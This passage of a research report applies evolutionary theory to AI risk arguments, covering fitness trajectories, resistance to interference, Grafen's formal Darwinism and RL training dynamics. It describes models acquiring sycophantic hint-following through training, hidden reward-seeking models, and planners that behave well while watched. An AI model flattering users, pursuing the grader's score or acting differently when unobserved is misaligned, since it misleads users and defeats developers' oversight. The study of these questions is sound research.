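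In the commentary *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) describe the result as confirming that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if fitness means success against the ancestor, but each step was an improvement against the rivals present at the time. A series of wins against the latest competitor is therefore weak evidence that a process is progressing towards anything.

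### Bacteria that are still improving

The best evidence for sustained improvement comes from the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, which began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can revive to compete against other generations.

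Two simple curves describe how fitness relative to the ancestor might change over *t* generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared them using curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431);

without a ceiling: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950.

The first curve can never exceed about 1.70. The second keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and eventually each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Fitness rose in all nine between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1 per cent. The first curve predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the second 3.9 per cent.

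No finite experiment can prove that fitness has no ceiling, but these populations had not reached one after 60,000 generations in an unchanging environment. *80,000 Generations* (2024), an announcement on the experiment's website, says the team was "pretty sure" the bacteria had reached their highest fitness yet, although nobody had measured it. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025 at 82,000 generations and had reached 82,500 by that November.

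The evidence suggests that the bacteria are getting better at growing in those flasks rather than going round in circles like the yeast. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of earlier competitions among 21 samples from one population, which showed no significant departure from a consistent ranking. Their own results also agreed with predictions from competitions against the ancestor.

Even so, a strain's fitness can change as it spreads. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, took five beneficial mutations from the experiment's early generations and built strains with one or two of them. They let pairs of strains compete, with one strain starting at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the population. In about 80 per cent of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, usually shrinking as the strain spread. This is partly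 because a fast-growing strain uses up the glucose sooner when it is common, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up.

That mechanism slows the winner without changing which strain wins. In at least two pairs, however, each strain had the advantage when it was rare, so the two could coexist. Some groups of three strains also had no consistent ranking when one strain made up nearly all or almost none of the mixture. Fitness can therefore rise for a long time even when it depends on how common each strain is, and researchers who test only equal mixtures can miss that dependence.

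Whether a process is still climbing can also depend on how the observer defines the quantity being measured. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the experiment's data with two standard measures, a strain's advantage per day of growth and its advantage per generation. Fitness rises in the long run on both, but which of the twelve populations is the fittest depends on the measure. Fink and Manhart also ran a simulation in which one measure levelled off early while the other kept rising. A conclusion is therefore safer if it holds under more than one reasonable definition.

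### The streetcar reply

The biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that a population that settles below the best available state has stopped only temporarily, like a streetcar at one of the stops before its last. Genetic details determine the early stops, but new mutations eventually get the population moving again. At the final stop, no available mutation could do better, so each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do.

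In the sickle-cell case, a mutation might protect against malaria without causing anaemia. If everyone who carried the new allele had a fitness of 1, compared with the population average of 0.911, the allele would become about 10 per cent more common each generation while it was rare. It would take roughly 75 generations to spread from one in 10,000 alleles to one in 10, which for humans is nearly two thousand years, not counting the wait for the mutation to appear.

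If malaria disappeared in the meantime, the new allele would lose its advantage. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who obtained similar results, stated explicitly that the selection pressure on the trait must stay the same while the population moves slowly from one stop to the next. They expected populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a temporary stop.

Birch adds that the argument describes the final stop but gives no reason to think populations generally reach it. The argument also relies on mutation to remove genetic obstacles, so it doesn't imply that selection alone finds the optimum. Populations that keep cycling may never reach a final stop. Even a final stop may be bad for the population as a whole, as when defectors replace all the cooperators.

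The streetcar argument is therefore most useful for comparing how fast the process gets past its obstacles with how fast its surroundings change. When the surroundings change faster, where the process has currently stopped is a better guide to its behaviour than where it would ideally end up.

### Conditions to check

This comparison fits Birch's proposal to look for principles that hold only under stated conditions. Some traits come close to the best available option, so suitable conditions must have held while they evolved. These conditions might concern how organisms mate, how they affect each other and how often mutations arise. Once the conditions are stated, evidence can count against a claim that fitness was maximized.

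The same approach works for any distributed process. Someone who expects a process to settle at a peak of some quantity should check the following conditions and be less confident for each one that fails. A failed condition doesn't make the process safe, since the process may settle somewhere worse.

- **The success of each type depends little on how common the types are.** It helps to test each one when it is rare, common and nearly universal, since an equal mixture can hide the effect.
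- **Successful combinations survive copying.** If a company imitates half of a rival's methods, the mixture may work worse than either company's original approach, much like the new combinations of alleles in the two-gene example.
- **The types have a consistent ranking.** New versions should compete against much older ones as well as their immediate predecessors. If the ranking is circular, it also matters whether the parts compete with everyone or only with their neighbours.
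- **Competition inside the parts doesn't work against the whole.** The viruses in the yeast cells spread at the expense of a defence that their hosts later needed. Departments competing for a company's budget could weaken the company in a similar way.
- **New options keep appearing.** Without them, the process can get stuck at a compromise like the sickle-cell equilibrium, even in surroundings that never change.
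- **The surroundings stay the same for long enough.** The relevant time is how long the process takes to get from one temporary stop to the next, which may be many generations for a population or several product cycles for a market.

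## Checking whether the process looks ahead and resists interference

A planner can predict where each route leads, accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and prepare for an obstacle before meeting it, rather than wait for a lucky mutation to get past it. Its resistance to interference comes from this foresight. Natural selection has far less foresight, yet it regularly produces bacteria that resist antibiotics. Anyone judging a distributed process therefore has to check for foresight and resistance to interference separately.

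### How populations cross stretches of lower fitness

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants now, even if it leads to a dead end. This matters most when two mutations help only in combination. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes the simplest model, in which a mutation at either of two genes lowers fitness, but an organism with both is as fit as one with neither. In other versions, the pair makes the organism fitter. Biologists call the low-fitness stage with only one mutation a *fitness valley*. A planner that knew the pair would raise fitness would cross the valley, but selection tends to eliminate organisms with only one of the mutations.

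Populations sometimes get across anyway, because a slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance in a small population. By the standard formula for organisms with one copy of every gene, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has about a 1 in 300 chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation's chance is about 1 in 24 billion.

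A very large population can cross a fitness valley without the harmful mutation taking over, because some carriers are always present. Suppose each mutation occurs once in ten million births, and the first one lowers fitness by 10 per cent. A population of ten billion bacteria will then contain about 10,000 carriers at any time, and one of them will acquire the second mutation about once every 1,000 generations. With ten million bacteria, that would take about a million generations. In the simulations in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, populations of intermediate size were the least likely to cross a valley when an easier uphill path was available.

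Changing conditions can also remove the valley temporarily. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports an experiment with self-copying computer programs whose fitness depended on the logical operations they performed. Some populations evolved under a penalty for one simple operation. When the penalty was removed, they were fitter than populations that had never faced it. This may be because the penalty lowered the peak on which the other populations had got stuck.

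A process that has stalled may start moving again with little warning. In the mathematical model in *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment*, crossings are very rare but fast once they begin. A long standstill is therefore weak evidence that a process has stopped for good.

None of these routes involves foresight, because the first mutation is just as likely to arise, and to spread by chance, when no higher peak lies across the valley. A planner would enter valleys that lead to a higher peak more often than valleys that don't, and an observer can check for that difference.

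### Selection for the ability to evolve

Selection can, however, favour lineages that are good at producing useful mutations. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) worked with a bacterium that has two forms, one of which makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid. They required each lineage to switch repeatedly between the two forms by mutation. If a lineage failed to switch in time, they replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded.

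In one group of eight lineages, a gene that controls cellulose production acquired extra copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence. Gaining or losing copies turned the gene off or on, and each added copy made further changes more likely. The mutation rate in that gene eventually rose about 10,000-fold. Once lineages were switching this way, the share that failed at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent. Two other groups evolved a higher mutation rate across the whole genome, and the fourth group died out.

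Barnett and colleagues point out that repeated encounters with the same environments explain why the successful bacteria seem to anticipate the next change. The same two conditions had alternated throughout the experiment, and the lineages that were bad at switching had already died.

Selection can favour more variation even when conditions don't repeat. In a model from *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026), an organism's fitness falls with the square of its distance from the best possible trait value. Random variation with standard deviation σ then lowers average fitness by σ². For example, if an organism is 2 units from the best value and σ is 0.4, a change of 0.4 towards that value raises fitness by 2² − 1.6² = 1.44, and the same change away from it lowers fitness by 2.4² − 2² = 1.76. The average is a loss of 0.16, which equals σ². But the offspring that move closer to the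 best value leave many descendants, which may inherit both the improvement and the tendency to vary. For an organism already at the best value, every change is harmful, so selection reduces variation. In this model, therefore, the ability to evolve can increase after the environment changes without anything predicting the change.

Sceptics doubt that natural selection looks ahead well. In the simulations of *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, populations did not reach, or even keep, the mutation rates that were best for them in the long run, because harmful mutations reduce fitness immediately. *Beyond Darwin* suggests that the ability to evolve may be only a by-product of the flexibility bodies need to cope with growth, hunger and changing weather, which also helps them cope with mutations.

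### Whether evolution can learn

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) make the more ambitious claim that learning theory may explain how evolution produces such apparently intelligent designs. Learning systems use past experience to do well in new situations, and on this view evolution can too.

The formal parallel concerns the networks in which genes switch each other on and off. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, note that models of these networks have the same form as simple neural networks. The activity of gene *i* is

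*a*ᵢ = *f*(Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ),

where *b*ᵢⱼ is the strength of gene *j*'s influence on gene *i*, and *f* is a curve that keeps the activity within limits. One simple way to train a neural network is to alter a connection slightly and keep the change if performance improves. Mutation and selection do this to *b*ᵢⱼ, with fitness as the measure of performance. As a result, genes whose activity selection repeatedly favours together tend to become connected.

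Suppose that separate genes initially control the length of an animal's left and right legs. Some environments favour long legs and others short ones, but all of them favour legs that match. Selection will then favour a connection that makes both legs grow together. If a new environment favours medium-length legs, a single mutation can change both, so the lineage never has to pass through a lopsided stage. The lineage has never been in this environment, but it has in effect recorded that all the earlier ones favoured matching legs.

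In *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) simulated organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits on a landscape with many peaks. When each gene controlled one trait, evolution got stuck on lower peaks and never reached the highest fitness in 1,000 attempts. With a network of connections that had evolved on the same landscape, it reached the highest fitness from all 1,000 random starting points. Evolution on ordinary peaks had shaped the network to produce traits that go well together, and the rare best peaks shared that structure.

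Parallels with learning also bring its limits:

- **The future has to share some structure with the past.** In the simulations of Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, populations adapted quickly to new goals made up of familiar subgoals. The animal with connected legs would be at a disadvantage if its new environment favoured unequal ones.
- **The pace of change matters.** According to *How evolution learns to generalise*, environments that switch too quickly or too slowly can both leave a population with a rigid pattern of development that misses what the environments have in common.
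- **Evolution is a weak learner.** The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning in 2009. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) describes his result that it is strictly less powerful than two standard models of machine learning.

Some of the newer claims are untested. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, predicts that organisms with larger gene networks generalize better, as larger neural networks often do. He therefore expects yeast to generalize better than bacteria, but he presents no new data.

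The usual objection to saying that evolution has foresight is that it cannot adapt to something that hasn't happened yet. Kounios and colleagues answer that learning systems don't see the future either, and they are right that relying on the past doesn't rule out foresight, since people's predictions also rest on experience. But a planner can use its experience to compare particular actions and reject the bad ones without carrying them out. An evolved gene network makes good variants more likely, but organisms still have to try each one, and those with bad variants die. Evolution can learn, but it lacks foresight in this report's sense because it does not choose among options by their predicted results.

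### An argument that selection is far-sighted

The 2026 post *Fruit of Preterition* makes the opposite case. Its author wrote it in the AI safety training programme MATS and intends to apply the ideas to neural networks. The argument begins with chance, which hides small differences in fitness. In a population of effective size *N*, selection can detect a difference *s* only if

|*s*| × *N* ≥ 1.

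If selection were perfectly precise, it would eliminate anything with a small immediate cost. Because it isn't, a trait that pays off later can survive long enough to do so. Suppose a trait costs its bearer *s* and helps the lineage adapt to changes in its environment, which is worth δ. The post derives the condition

1/δ ≤ *N* ≤ 1/*s*.

With a disadvantage of 0.0001 and a benefit of 0.01, *N* has to be between 100 and 10,000. In a population of 1,000, for example, *sN* is 0.1, so the disadvantage is too small for selection to act on, while δ*N* is 10, so the benefit is large enough.

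The post also gives an example of a tribe that chooses where to live. In the Gardens, each generation has a 99 per cent chance of growing tenfold and a 1 per cent chance of dying out. On the Heath, the tribe always grows by a factor of 1.1. Average growth is much higher in the Gardens, at a factor of 9.9, but a tribe there has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500. In the long run only Heath-dwellers remain, and a mutation that made them prefer the Gardens would be as bad for the lineage as one that killed immediately. The post concludes that selection should eventually favour ways of preventing such mutations, even at some cost, as if it had foresight.

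This conclusion depends heavily on the disaster killing everyone. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, which is ln 1.1 = 0.095 on the Heath. If one in 1,000 people survived each disaster in the Gardens, the average there would be

0.99 × ln 10 + 0.01 × ln 0.001 = 2.21,

and the Garden-dwellers would win easily. The example also assumes that the whole tribe chooses together and that the Garden-dwellers, who multiply much faster, don't take over the Heath before disaster strikes.

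The post acknowledges such limits, calling its derivation very heuristic and its tribe model contrived, and saying that spectacular cases seem uncommon in biology. Its clearest real example is *bet-hedging*, in which a lineage gives up some average success to reduce the risk of dying out. Even there, selection prepares a lineage only for disasters that have already destroyed other lineages. A planner could read about the plague and move before anyone died in the Gardens, but selection favours staying out of them only after someone has died there.

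### Resistance that nobody plans

Selection can overcome an intervention without foresight. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed this happening on a 120 by 60 centimetre plate. They divided the plate into bands of jelly with increasing doses of an antibiotic towards the middle, and released *E. coli* in the drug-free bands at the ends. The doses rose in tenfold steps, from 3 to 3,000 times the amount that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing for trimethoprim, and from 20 to 20,000 times for ciprofloxacin.

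The bacteria spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Eventually a resistant mutant appeared at the edge, and its descendants fanned out across the next band until the dose beyond it stopped them. They covered the strongest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days and the strongest dose of ciprofloxacin in 12.

No cell represented the drug as a threat or the middle of the plate as a goal. Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing edge, where less resistant relatives blocked their way, whereas a planner would have moved them to the front. When the researchers moved such mutants ahead of the edge, the mutants grew in doses that the leading bacteria could not survive.

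When Baym and colleagues placed the highest dose directly beside a drug-free band, no bacterial lineage adapted to it. Adding a band with a moderate dose in between made adaptation possible, though too high an intermediate dose slowed it. Increasing an intervention step by step can therefore produce resistance to a dose that would have worked at the start.

The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40 per cent of the bacterium-drug combinations it monitored. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million.

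### How people have beaten selection

Doctors can make the necessary step too large by giving two drugs at once. Suppose resistance to each drug arises independently in one of every 10⁸ bacteria, and an infection contains 10¹⁰ bacteria. About 100 of them will resist the first drug, and another 100 the second. Resistance to both arises in one of every 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ bacteria, so only about one such infection in a million contains a bacterium that can survive the combination.

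Giving the same drugs one after the other could fail in nearly every patient. The first drug would leave 100 resistant cells. If those grew back to 10¹⁰ cells, about 100 of them would resist the second drug too.

The calculation assumes independence, which does not always hold. On the giant plate, some mutations affected genes that protect bacteria against many poisons at once. Other lineages had defects in the machinery that corrects copying errors, so they mutated faster. The table uses illustrative rates to show how much this could matter.

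| What a cell needs to survive both drugs | How often it arises | Expected number among 10¹⁰ cells |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two independent mutations | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.000001 |
| The same two, if every cell mutates 100 times as often | 1 in 10¹² | 0.01 |
| One mutation that protects against both drugs | 1 in 10⁹ | 10 |

Combinations work well when doctors choose the drugs carefully. In the 1940s, streptomycin alone often stopped working against tuberculosis because the bacteria became resistant, and adding a second drug made resistance much rarer. Since the 1990s, combinations of three drugs have kept HIV under control in most patients who take them consistently, although the virus mutates very quickly.

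With smallpox, people ended the whole process by eradicating the virus. The virus infected only humans, made nearly everyone it infected visibly ill, and left survivors immune. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Vaccination had put selection pressure on the virus since 1796, but no vaccine-resistant strain ever took hold. Routine vaccination ended after the virus was gone, and a planner in the virus's position might have stayed hidden until then.

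### Telling anticipation from adaptation

A planner can learn of an intervention before it happens, behave well while people are watching, and act once they stop. A selection process responds to interference that has already affected it, or to similar pressures it has already faced, so resistance to a new intervention may exist before anyone uses it. For example, some bacteria carried genes for resisting antibiotics long before doctors used these drugs, because soil microbes make similar poisons.

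A process can therefore have resistance before an intervention without anticipating it. A better test of anticipation is whether the resistance depends on the plan to intervene. Suppose a researcher grows 1,000 drug-free cultures and randomly picks half for treatment the next day. Both halves will contain the same number of resistant cells on average, because the choice doesn't affect the bacteria until the drug arrives. If the parts of some other process start taking precautions as soon as people announce a plan to intervene, something in that process is making predictions.

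Hiding isn't proof of planning either. For centuries, farmers weeding rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognize, and a form evolved that looks like young rice. The disguise took many generations of weeding to evolve, whereas a planner could have adopted one before the first weeding.

These differences affect how people should intervene, because a small trial shows a planner what they intend but is fairly safe on an isolated part of a selection process. Repeated half-measures on the whole selection process favor whatever survives them, so it is better to block several routes at once, early, and with enough force that nothing survives.

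### Which threat arguments survive

For a process that doesn't look ahead, a weaker warning replaces the argument from instrumental convergence. Repeated, incomplete attempts to shut the process down can make it harder to stop.

The argument about competition without a villain still mostly holds, since Critch's control loop only has to react to obstacles. Remedies from medicine are harder to apply to companies, because doctors can try to kill every bacterium in a patient, but nobody wants to eliminate every company in an economy people depend on. Regulators can still block several routes at once.

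Over-optimization of a proxy and inner misalignment survive as well, because neither requires the process itself to look ahead or resist interference.

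## Checking whether the selected parts are maximizers themselves

Inner misalignment depends on what the selected agents pursue, so checks on the process as a whole can't determine whether it occurs. Natural selection, for example, can produce animals that have goals even if it has none itself. In biology, the corresponding question is whether MAX-C and MAX-D are true, meaning whether selection leads to organisms that each do the best they can for themselves. Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project is the most rigorous attempt to connect selection with that kind of individual success.

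### Grafen's four links

Grafen's proof connects two kinds of mathematics. The first kind follows gene frequencies. Each organism gets a *p-score*, which can be any number that offspring inherit by averaging what their parents pass on, such as the share of an organism's gene copies that are a particular allele. If inheritance is fair, the Price equation reduces to

Δp̄ = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)/w̄,

where *w*ᵢ is an organism's number of offspring and *p*ᵢ is its p-score. The covariance is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. Suppose four organisms that copy themselves leave 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring, and only the last two carry a certain allele. The covariance is 1.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the allele's frequency rises by 0.25/2 = 0.125. A direct count agrees, since 5 of the 8 offspring carry the allele, compared with half of the parents.

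The second kind comes from economics. An *optimization programme* has a strategy set, which lists the possible phenotypes, and a maximand, which assigns each phenotype a number. The solution is the phenotype with the highest number. Grafen's maximand is an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average. For a bird, the strategy set might be clutches of three, four, five or six eggs. If these produce 2.1, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.4 surviving chicks on average, the solution is five eggs.

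Two more terms connect the two halves. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some possible p-score would change in the next generation. The p-score can be hypothetical, so any difference in fitness creates scope, even a difference that no actual gene causes. There is *potential for positive selection* if the strategy set contains a phenotype that selection would favour if it were present. For the birds, the links are as follows.

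1. If every bird lays five eggs, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If every bird lays four eggs, there is no scope, because all are equally fit, but there is potential, because birds that laid five would do better.
3. If some birds lay four eggs and others five, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the maximand.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every bird lays five eggs.

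The fourth link follows from the others. If the birds differed in success, there would be scope, and if they all did equally badly, there would be potential. So if there is neither, all of them must be doing as well as they can.

The links assume that there is no mutation and that no allele gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. They also assume that all organisms face the same problem, so if two of them swapped phenotypes, they would also swap their expected success. This fails if some birds live where there is enough food to raise six chicks while others can barely feed four. An organism's success also can't depend on how common the other phenotypes are, and in Grafen's first version, from 2002, it couldn't depend on social behaviour either.

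### Inclusive fitness as the maximand

Social behaviour is a problem for the first version because some animals help others at a cost to themselves. The biologist William Hamilton explained how selection could favour this. If helping costs the helper *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* extra offspring, the behaviour spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is ½. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more gains ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so helping spreads. If the same help goes to a half-sister, for whom *r* is ¼, the result is −0.25 and helping dies out.

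Birch recounts that in 2006 Grafen proved the four links for social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the maximand. For organisms that don't affect each other, inclusive fitness is their own reproductive success, so the earlier result becomes a special case. Inclusive fitness is therefore a better candidate for a universal maximand of animal behaviour, if one exists, than an animal's own number of offspring.

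The extension assumes that the effects of different helpers add up. Suppose two sisters can each help a third by giving up one offspring of their own. One helper gives the third sister three extra offspring, but two helpers together give her only four. Helping alone is worth +0.5 to the helper, as before. If the other sister already helps, a second helper adds only one offspring, which is worth ½ × 1 − 1 = −0.5. The value of helping now depends on what the other sister does, so no fixed number describes it.

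Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, notes that Hamilton's rule can hold without this assumption if *b* and *c* are replaced with statistical estimates from the present population. But those estimates can change as the population does, just as Fisher's average effects can, so the rule gives the current direction of selection without showing that individuals always maximize any particular quantity. Other theorists have found several possible maximands in social settings. Paternotte also examines the opposite approach, which starts with a quantity that individuals maximize in one simple game and tests whether they still maximize it when the game changes. He concludes that a single function that individuals maximize in every setting is unlikely to exist.

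### What the links leave out

According to Birch, Grafen's links don't give ecologists the proof they would like, that populations settle where individuals maximize their fitness. He argues that having neither scope nor potential for selection is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium.

The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium but has both scope and potential, since its members differ in fitness and selection would favour protection from malaria without anaemia. Conversely, a population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele has neither, yet that state lasts only one generation. Grafen pointed out such cases himself and admitted that they might cast doubt on the value of the links.

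The streetcar argument can't close this gap, because it relies on new mutations and the links assume that there are none.

MAX-D doesn't follow either, because the third link holds both for a population that steadily improves and for one that cycles as in rock-paper-scissors. Evidence that a process always favours the better performers is therefore not evidence that its surviving parts perform nearly as well as they could.

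### Doing one's best given what the others do

Grafen's links also assume that success doesn't depend on the mix of phenotypes, though it often does. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix as part of the shared environment. An organism can then have a best phenotype relative to that mix, even if a different phenotype is best a generation later.

This leads to *conditional maximization*, in which each individual does the best it can given what the others do. Economists call a state in which every individual does this a *Nash equilibrium*. Suppose two neighbouring trees compete for light, and growing a tall trunk takes resources that a tree could use to make seeds. The table gives the number of seeds one tree produces.

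| | Neighbour is short | Neighbour is tall |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Tree is short** | 10 | 4 |
| **Tree is tall** | 12 | 6 |

A tree produces more seeds if it is tall, whatever its neighbour's height, so selection favours height until both trees are tall. Each tree then produces as many seeds as it can given its neighbour's height, but that is only 6, and each would produce 10 if both were short. MAX-C therefore holds in the conditional sense, and MAX-A fails.

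Because the maximization is conditional, an intervention that changes only one part helps the parts that haven't changed. A forester who replaced one of the tall trees with a short variety would cut that tree's seeds from 6 to 4 and double its neighbour's to 12. To get 10 seeds from each tree, the forester would have to remove the advantage of height for all of them, for instance by cutting every tree to the same level.

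Selection can favour a tree that has no goal. The tree may follow a simple rule, such as growing towards the light, that happened to work well where its ancestors lived. The same rule might waste its resources under a lamp in a greenhouse. We can only tell whether a selected part *pursues* the quantity that selection favoured by observing it in conditions where its old habits no longer produce that quantity.

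### Whether humans maximize their fitness

Writers on AI alignment argue about humans because people have been living in such conditions for some time. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argued in 2022 that humans aren't fitness maximizers. People regularly forgo having children for other things they value. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would be eager to donate to sperm banks, but few men are.

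Soares is not reassured by the idea that natural selection is too incoherent to want anything, which would mean that people can't have failed it. AI developers do want something, and they also rely on a selection process that has no understanding of what they want. If such a process can produce capable agents whose goals nobody chose, its lack of intentions doesn't make those agents safer.

Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that evolution had succeeded. Measured by gene copies, humans are doing extremely well, with about eight billion people alive compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The human population soared after people became clever enough to invent farming and medicine, whereas one might have expected it to collapse if intelligence had led people away from what selection favoured.

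Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was among those who disputed this. A population can grow because its members want food, safety and families, even if none of them wants more copies of their genes, so its size alone doesn't show what they want. Those wants led to more children when most children died young and contraception was unreliable, but now they lead to fewer, and birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant.

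Also in 2023, Kaj Sotala objected to the terms of the debate, arguing that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection acts and isn't its target. Selection favours particular traits in a given environment, such as thick fur in the cold or an appetite for sugar where food is scarce. On this view, people who still enjoy food, sex and the respect of their neighbours have kept much of what selection gave them, and contraception doesn't show that they missed a target.

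His distinction is sound, but one can object that all those favoured traits had fitness in common, and that fitness lets biologists predict which new trait will spread. The distinction also applies to AI. A training score measures how strongly training reinforces each behaviour, but the model acquires the behaviours themselves. That explains how a model could end up with goals other than a high score, but those goals need not be the ones its developers wanted.

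Much of this disagreement is about which quantity to score, and the participants could settle on all the facts and still reach different verdicts.

| Quantity scored | How humans do |
|---|---|
| Copies of human genes now, compared with the past | Extremely well |
| Copies now, compared with how many people could produce if they tried | Badly |
| Whether people aim to spread their genes | Most don't |
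| Whether people still seek what selection favoured, such as food and status | Mostly they do |

The argument about inner misalignment concerns what agents do once they have options that the selecting process never tested. The third row is the most relevant to that question, so Soares's position is stronger here. The first row still counts against the stronger claim that selected agents quickly destroy whatever the process favoured, because humans haven't done so.

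Two factual questions remain in dispute: what people will do with their genes as technology gives them more choice, and how closely AI training resembles evolution. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the resemblance is too weak for evolution to be much of a guide. Evolution changes genes, which set up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns most of what it knows within one lifetime, and much of that knowledge is lost when it dies. AI training adjusts the network that produces the behavior. Developers can also retrain that network when conditions change, while natural selection needs many generations to respond to a change such as contraception.

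The differences Pope points out are real, so the human case can show only that selection *can* produce agents with other goals. Finding out how often AI training does so requires experiments on AI models, and researchers ran several in 2026.

### How traits spread during training

The experiments concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores its answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the model's possible answers as a population. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an answer, and ω the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

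Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*],

where E is an average over the answers before the step. This is the Price equation again. The second term is zero for any trait that one can read off the answer, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model gives it.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The others must then become 0.95 times as likely to keep the total at 100 per cent. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24 per cent. The rise is the same whether the grader rewarded the flattery or something that usually came with it. Soubki and colleagues call the second case *trait hitchhiking*.

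They produced it in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by training it on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The grader rewarded only correct answers, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. After 100 training steps, they tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, hardly followed them at all.

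The break falls where one would expect, because with four options a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, while a weak model can easily improve its score by following one that is right half the time. The grader never rewarded agreement itself, but training still produced a model that agrees with people who are wrong. The covariances summed over the whole run matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033.

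A second experiment followed 15 internal features of a larger model as it trained on grade-school maths problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The correlation between the predicted and measured change at each step was 0.98. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which ordinary training doesn't do. They also acknowledge that the equation accounts for a change between two versions of the model and can't be used to forecast the rest of a training run.

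Forecasting requires a rule for how strongly training reinforces each behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows one from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and those attempts score above the average for their task by a normalized amount Ā, each batch of training raises the logarithm of its weight by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

The constant κη depends on the training recipe and can be estimated from a single run. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in half of all attempts gains 50 times as much per batch as one that appears in 1 per cent of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a behaviour's advantage and its frequency before reinforcement learning together predicted later behaviour better than the starting frequency alone. The same method correctly predicted that certain changes to the reward would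 suppress misbehaviour.

Under this rule, the average reward rises at the rate κησ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for attempts at the same task. This closely resembles Fisher's theorem, but the rate contains σ instead of the variance because the training method divides each score by the spread of scores. A grader that scores each answer separately also removes the frequency dependence that lets mean fitness fall. Reinforcement learning with a fixed grader therefore comes closer than natural selection to reliably increasing one quantity, though that quantity is the grader's score, which may not be what the developers want.

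### Whether models come to pursue the score

A model can follow hints out of habit, without representing a grader. A *reward-seeker* is more like the agents in threat arguments, because it represents the grader and chooses actions it predicts the grader will reward. It is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a model that pursues its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Under that condition, training does not penalize reward-seeking either.

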